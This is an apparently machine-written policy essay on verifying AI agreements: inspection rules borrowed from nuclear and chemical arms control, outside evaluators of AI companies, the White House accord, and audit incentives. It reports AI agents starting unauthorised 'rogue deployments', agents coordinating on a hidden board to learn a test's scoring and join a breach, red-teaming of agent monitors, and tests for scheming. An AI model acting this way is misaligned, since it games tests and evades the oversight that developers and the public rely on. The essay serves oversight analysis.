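Choosing sites at random addresses the fear that inspectors will single out one country or follow a rival's instructions. It also avoids the embarrassment of a challenge inspection, because a random visit doesn't imply an accusation. ABACC and the IAEA jointly carry out random inspections at short notice. But random inspections, like random checks of a developer's records, can't reveal an undeclared site.

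For suspected secret sites, the voting rule can decide whether an inspection takes place. The OPCW's council can stop a challenge inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Under the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which is not in force, an inspection could start only if 30 of 51 council members voted for it. If 15 of the OPCW council's 41 members supported an inspection, 15 opposed it and 11 abstained, the inspection would go ahead, because stopping it takes 31 votes. The same vote would block the inspection if starting one required a majority of all members.

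An automatic trigger goes further by removing the vote. For example, inspectors might visit whenever a data centre's records failed an agreed number of checks. The accused country's friends could then no longer vote to protect it, but errors would be more serious. Faulty sensors could send inspectors to an innocent site, and a hostile party could learn exactly how much it can do without setting off the trigger.

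Vetoes reassure governments that a joint body can't act against them, but they also let one uncooperative government stop its work. The commission that handled disputes under New START worked by consensus, and Russia had stopped attending by the time the United States formally accused it of a breach. Critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the technology lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. Negotiators could let experts decide technical questions by majority and keep the veto for penalties and treaty changes, though a great power that lost an important technical vote might still leave.

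### What inspectors may see and pass on

Managed access lets a country protect secrets during an inspection as long as it shows its compliance another way. Under the chemical weapons ban, it can cover equipment, switch off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. In 2004 Brazil put its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, behind panels at its plant in Resende. After months of argument, the IAEA agreed to check the pipes and the uranium going in and out instead of viewing the centrifuges. The compromise protected the design of the machines, but a cover can also hide what inspectors are looking for, and similar arguments in AI could last longer than a training run.

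Governments also worry about how information from inspections will be used afterwards. In Iraq, inspectors' visits became useful to people planning a coup. A joint body's rules can forbid it from giving its members raw data, site plans or the names of staff, and require it to report only its conclusions, but members then have to trust those conclusions without seeing the data behind them. They could at least ask two laboratories to examine the same evidence separately, as the OPCW did with the Ukrainian samples.

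Monitoring equipment can also be designed to send less data. ABACC and the IAEA receive remote reports on whether their instruments are working, so they can repair a fault before losing track of nuclear material. A data centre's owner might accept a similar signal from a power sensor much sooner than a live feed of every reading. Inspectors could collect the full record during a visit.

### An inspectorate for AI

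Most designs for an AI inspectorate borrow from one or both of the nuclear models. Some researchers have proposed an international body that certifies each country's regulator, which then inspects companies. This resembles safeguards and would keep most secrets within each country, but it works only if regulators are willing to find fault with their own countries' leading companies. Daley's technical body, which the United States and China would run together, is closer to arms control. In November 2025 researchers at MIRI drafted a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the same two countries would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips.

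Harack and colleagues suggest a less intrusive way to start. They think countries can already verify agreements to pool AI resources, because a shared institution normally shows its members how it uses their contributions. The United States and China could therefore begin by paying for a data centre that both had verified, and use it to check small samples of each other's work. This would give them a working institution before they had to agree on a general right of inspection.

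If they went on to limit training runs, the experience of the four older arrangements suggests some rules:

- **Staff:** Each team would have an American, a Chinese and a third inspector from a country both accept. Only the third would handle material that could reveal commercial secrets.
- **Sites:** The body would choose most sites at random from the declared list. Each side could also demand a fixed number of other visits a year without giving a reason.
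- **Triggers:** An agreed number of failed checks would lead to a visit within days unless both governments cancelled it.
- **Data:** Files would stay in the host country under both sides' guard, and only the team's conclusions would leave.
- **Findings:** A technical panel would decide whether a run broke the limit. Governments would decide what to do about it.

If each side can demand a set number of visits a year, a request seems routine rather than accusatory. A government that has ten visits a year and will lose any it doesn't use has less to explain when it asks for one. It can also protect its sources by mixing sites it suspects with sites it doesn't. However, it could use some of its visits for spying, so the host would need managed access, which limits what inspectors can see.

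A third member matters in a joint inspection body because two equal sides can deadlock. When the OPCW's council votes on stopping a challenge inspection, neither the country that requested the inspection nor the country to be inspected can take part. In a two-member body, that rule would leave nobody to vote. A third member could break the tie, but the two governments would have to agree on who it was, and that might take them as long as negotiating the rest of the treaty.

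The parties would also need an equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, the amount of missing nuclear material that inspectors must be able to detect. For AI, this might be the compute needed for one forbidden training run. Unlike the amount of uranium-235 in a bomb, this figure would keep falling as training became more efficient.

An AI agreement that exempted small data centres could leave a gap in oversight, as simpler rules for some countries have done in nuclear inspections. The IAEA has long had such rules for countries with little or no nuclear material. It replaced them in 2005 because they restricted inspectors too much, but some countries kept the old version. According to a 2025 document, the IAEA can no longer reach a conclusion about those countries. Countries exempted under an AI agreement would also have little reason to give up their exemption later, so negotiators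 could make every exemption expire after a year or two.

### Capture, delay and espionage

The companies or governments that an international AI body oversees could capture it. Its experts would come from a small industry, and many would hope to return. Governments also have influence through funding. The United States, for example, pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. Cross-inspection would partly address the problem, because a Chinese engineer has little reason to protect an American company. Barring experts from working for inspected companies for a few years after they leave the body would also help, but it would make recruitment harder. Both governments could pay several years' contributions in advance, so that neither could cut off the money during a dispute.

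Speed is a more serious objection. Inspectors began investigating Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, but the IAEA's board did not formally find Iran in breach until 2005. Three years would be far too long for AI. However, most of that delay was political, and inspections themselves can be fast. Under the chemical weapons ban, a country gets at least 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team arrives and must let it into the site no more than 108 hours later, so the whole process can be completed within five days. It is uncertain whether this would happen in practice, because nobody has tried it and many members have not made basic preparations. As of May 2025, 107 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its inspectors could use.

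Technical limits would also have to change faster than treaties usually do. The members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, without a new round of ratification. An AI body could use a similar rule to lower its compute threshold. Washington and Beijing would probably insist that both agree to any change, which would let either one block it. They could limit the effect of a veto by setting a threshold that falls automatically every six months unless both vote to keep it.

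An inspectorate would attract spies. In April 2018 the Netherlands caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network, and expelled them. An AI body with copies of model weights would be an even more valuable target, and an insider could do more damage than an outside hacker. The best protection is to prevent the body from holding weights, code or data, which the rule on leaving files in the host country would do.

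Inspectors would still learn things about each data centre that could help a saboteur. Satellites already reveal the location of most large sites, so the added danger comes mainly from details such as cooling systems and security routines. A joint body could let inspectors review these details on site without taking copies, but the body would then have less evidence if the two governments later disagreed about what the inspectors had seen.

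## Outside evaluators for rival AI companies

Rival AI companies have begun to let outsiders inspect their work without waiting for a treaty. They are much less willing to let each other inspect it, because a competitor could use what it learned to improve its own products, whereas a nonprofit that builds no models has no such products. An outsider who works with several companies can also tell whether a problem is unique to one of them.

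METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, has gone furthest as an outside evaluator for rival AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information about the AI agents they use internally for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies would probably not have shown each other this information. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

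An outside evaluator has to keep each company's secrets to be useful to rivals. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and withholds the highest level from most of its own staff. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The companies still fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But staff may speak less frankly with a colleague watching, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't compare it with the rest.

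### Where a company can steer the result

An evaluation has six stages, and a company can influence each of them:

| Stage | What should happen | How the company can steer it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The two sides agree which questions to answer | It leaves out the most awkward ones |
| Access | The evaluator sees models, records and staff | It withholds files or picks whom the evaluator meets |
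| Testing | The evaluator runs its own tests and follows up surprises | It allows too little time or computing power |
| Redaction | The company removes genuine secrets | It removes the evidence for an unwelcome finding |
| Publication | The evaluator reports its methods, findings and limits | It demands approval, delays the report or softens the wording |
| Action | The company fixes the problem or stops the work | It does nothing |

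Setting the scope is the easiest stage to manipulate unnoticed, because readers of a finished report rarely know which questions the company refused. Redactions leave a visible gap, and an evaluator that has seen the full text can judge them. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts and could comment on what Anthropic had removed. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

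Companies and evaluators have clashed most openly over publication. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators editorial independence in September 2026, but Reuters's sources said both were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Some of this conflict is hard to avoid, because a detail of how a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best explanation of why the model misbehaves.

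Companies act most readily on findings that serve their own interests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI first thought that attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI had a strong reason to fix such flaws because they endangered its customers. A finding that it should postpone a profitable model would be a harder test of whether it acts on what outside evaluators tell it.

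### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Competitors have tested each other's models at least once. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards because they would have interfered with the tests.

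Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially by helping people misuse them. Models from both companies had some tendency to flatter users. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at prioritising some instructions over others but weaker at resisting attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. The Claude models' results on tests for scheming, or secretly pursuing other aims, ranged from especially good to especially bad.

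Both companies publicly criticised a rival and accepted criticism in return, which a declaration of principles would not have required. But they exposed little that was secret. The tests did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, and could not show how either company trained its models or used them internally. Both companies later said their newer models had improved, but each was describing its own product, and neither was obliged to repeat the exercise.

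About a month before the results appeared, Anthropic stopped OpenAI from using Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. Anthropic made an exception for evaluation and safety work. Rivals can therefore continue limited cooperation on safety during a commercial dispute.

### Six days with the Hugging Face evidence

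The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a much more intrusive inquiry. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, study the agents that had carried out the breach. The researchers had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

METR's report in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The 700 or so that joined the attack seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. Outside testers who saw only the finished model would probably have missed this, because the evidence was in OpenAI's internal logs.

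The three researchers did not have time to read the logs themselves. Working eight hours a day for six days, they would have had to read about eight messages a minute. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. The findings about what happened are therefore better supported than those about why it happened.

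OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, according to a Reuters story relayed by RBC-Ukraine. The researchers said that the main findings had survived, but readers can't verify this because they can't compare the drafts.

Some follow-up work has looked at whether OpenAI would notice such behaviour sooner. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR had also found several in a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

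### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and ask why the company made a decision, instead of receiving the model shortly before release.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material. According to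 UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

Other evaluators get less access. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, examine narrow questions and need permission to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will receive more information and publish without approval. Anthropic says it may promote SecureBio after its current review, so an evaluator can earn more access by keeping secrets. Evaluators may also learn that a company is more likely to promote those it finds agreeable.

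Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that those banks receive whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order changes, while METR can only publish. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned models in high-stakes settings and one on automated research.

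OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | Narrower than METR had proposed |
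| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | About six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms allow serious work. The assessors can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company and publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. However, Apollo can tell its readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

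The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed make a similar criticism. They had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face inquiry, and OpenAI said it dismissed them for reasons involving improper sharing of information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they may make other employees careful about what they tell the next evaluator.

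### The White House accord, clause by clause

Six companies made a broader promise on 29 September, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Other executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended without signing, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes. The table follows the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

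| Clause | What each company should do | Who checks | Stated consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking | The company | None |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and fix any problems | The company | None |
| External auditor | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | An outsider | None |
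| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | The company's own directors | None |
| Shared standards | Meet the other signatories regularly to set standards and best practices | Nobody | None |

*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, examines this language. Its author is a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord introduces its four layers of control with "we believe each company should", and the author points out that nobody can prove a company has broken a belief. The stronger "will" appears only in the promise to hold meetings. The accord also states that the companies "are committed" to the controls and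 audits, but it sets no deadline or measure of success.

The companies also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each can therefore pick its own evaluator, define the evaluator's task and declare that it has complied. The auditor examines whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company that set weak goals for its controls could pass.

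At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance. Outsiders can now see whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but not whether it gave the auditor enough access.

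Any penalty would have to come from outside the accord. A company that falsely claimed to be complying might face legal action for deceiving consumers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has already sued OpenAI over what its attorney general calls a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. Such a lawsuit can punish a company years after the harm, while an auditor is supposed to find the problem before the harm occurs.

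Illinois will instead require annual independent audits by law from 2028, so a developer covered by the law will not be able to skip a year because it is busy or expects a bad result. However, companies will release several generations of models before the first audit is due. A legal duty also does not ensure that the auditor will be honest, as a long-running scheme in India shows.

### What changed auditors' reports in Gujarat

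In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered many polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system for two years with 473 factories, assigning 233 to it at random and leaving the other 240 under the old rules. They published the results in 2013.

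Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. If every factory that auditors reported as over the limit really was, then 52 of every 93 factories with a clean report were over it too. That is about 56%, close to the 59% for all factories, so the regulator learned almost nothing from a clean report.

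Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful in the factories under the new rules, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

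Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor earns 10 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years. If an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client by 60 percentage points, it costs the auditor an average of 30 in lost fees. If a second team checks one report in five and catches every false report it checks, the penalty for lying must be at least 150 to offset that loss. If a lottery decides who gets the next contract, an honest report costs the auditor nothing, so even a small penalty is enough to deter lying.

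The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which of them did most of the work. It is still the best evidence available on how to organise AI audits, and current practice has few of its features:

| Feature in Gujarat | AI evaluation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None: each company chooses its evaluators |
| Central payment | Partial: donors fund METR, but Anthropic pays Accenture |
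| Repeat checks | No regular system, only occasional overlap between reviews |
| Reward for accuracy | None |
| A regulator that receives the results and can punish | None under the accord |

Companies could adopt some of these features without a new law. They could pay into a common fund according to their size, let an independent office assign evaluators at random, and allow a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Random assignment would be difficult at first, because few teams can do the work and each needs months to learn a company's systems. It could begin with the second team, which has the narrower job.

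AI evaluators have a harder task than auditors reading a pollution meter. Two competent teams might disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. But they should agree on whether the company switched on its monitoring system, how many incidents it logged and whether it tested the version of the model it uses. Repeat checks would be most useful for facts like these.

### Money, access and careers

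Accenture's relationship with Anthropic most resembles the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an audit fee by offending Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

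METR relies on donations, although companies also give it free access to their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so no AI company can threaten its budget directly, but a company can still threaten to withdraw access. An evaluator that has built its work around unreleased models might soften a report to be sure of seeing the next model. Multi-year contracts or a law guaranteeing access would remove much of this pressure.

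Evaluators' careers create another conflict of interest. *Trump and the agreement on a 'spontaneous' AI border order* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, claims that several employees of audit bodies come from the companies they audit, though it names none of them and wrongly lists Microsoft as a signatory of the accord. The concern is still reasonable, and it applies equally to the staff of a joint inspection body. Evaluators can wait before taking a job at a company they assessed, declare their past employers, and sell any shares they own in AI companies.

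### Competition law

Companies that coordinate too closely on safety may break competition law. American and European rules restrict agreements between rivals that limit output or divide up a market, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it had to stop its members competing on price to keep buildings safe, ruling that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is bad for the public.

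Companies have abused technical cooperation before. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could similarly use a meeting on safety standards to agree on a low standard that suits them all. Of the accord's promises, the one to hold regular meetings needs the most legal care, and a president's signature does not exempt those meetings from competition law.

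An outside evaluator reduces the antitrust risk because it can collect sensitive information from each company and publish only safety findings, and each company can then decide on its own what to do. Rivals can usually also share test methods and warnings about security flaws. They should not use the evaluator to exchange release dates or prices, since antitrust law also covers agreements made through an intermediary. If several companies wanted to pause training together, they would be much safer legally with a government order or an exemption from Congress than with a private agreement.

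### Whether voluntary audits mislead the public

Critics worry that a company can gain credibility from a weak audit, because customers and legislators may forget that the company chose the questions the independent experts examined. Voluntary audits could then delay a law that would have required better ones. Mother Jones raises part of this concern about OpenAI's four assessments, because OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and set different terms for each.

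The strongest reply is that limited access has already produced information that companies might not have published. The Hugging Face inquiry revealed how hundreds of agents had coordinated, and three weeks of attacks exposed weaknesses in monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators also need practice before anyone can write good rules for them. If they had refused every imperfect offer of access, they would have less evidence and fewer trained people.

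This reply works for evaluations that look for problems, because a weakness found in a narrow search is still real. It is much weaker when an evaluation finds none. If a company can choose the scope, staff and evidence, an unsafe company may be almost as likely to pass as a safe one, as in Gujarat. The public should therefore give a reported failure more weight than a pass.

If companies can withdraw from an evaluation without anyone knowing, the published reports will give a misleading picture, because they will mostly cover companies that expected to do well. An evaluator can reduce this bias by announcing each evaluation before it starts, then publishing what it asked to see, what the company refused to show, and which conclusions would change if the missing evidence were unfavorable.
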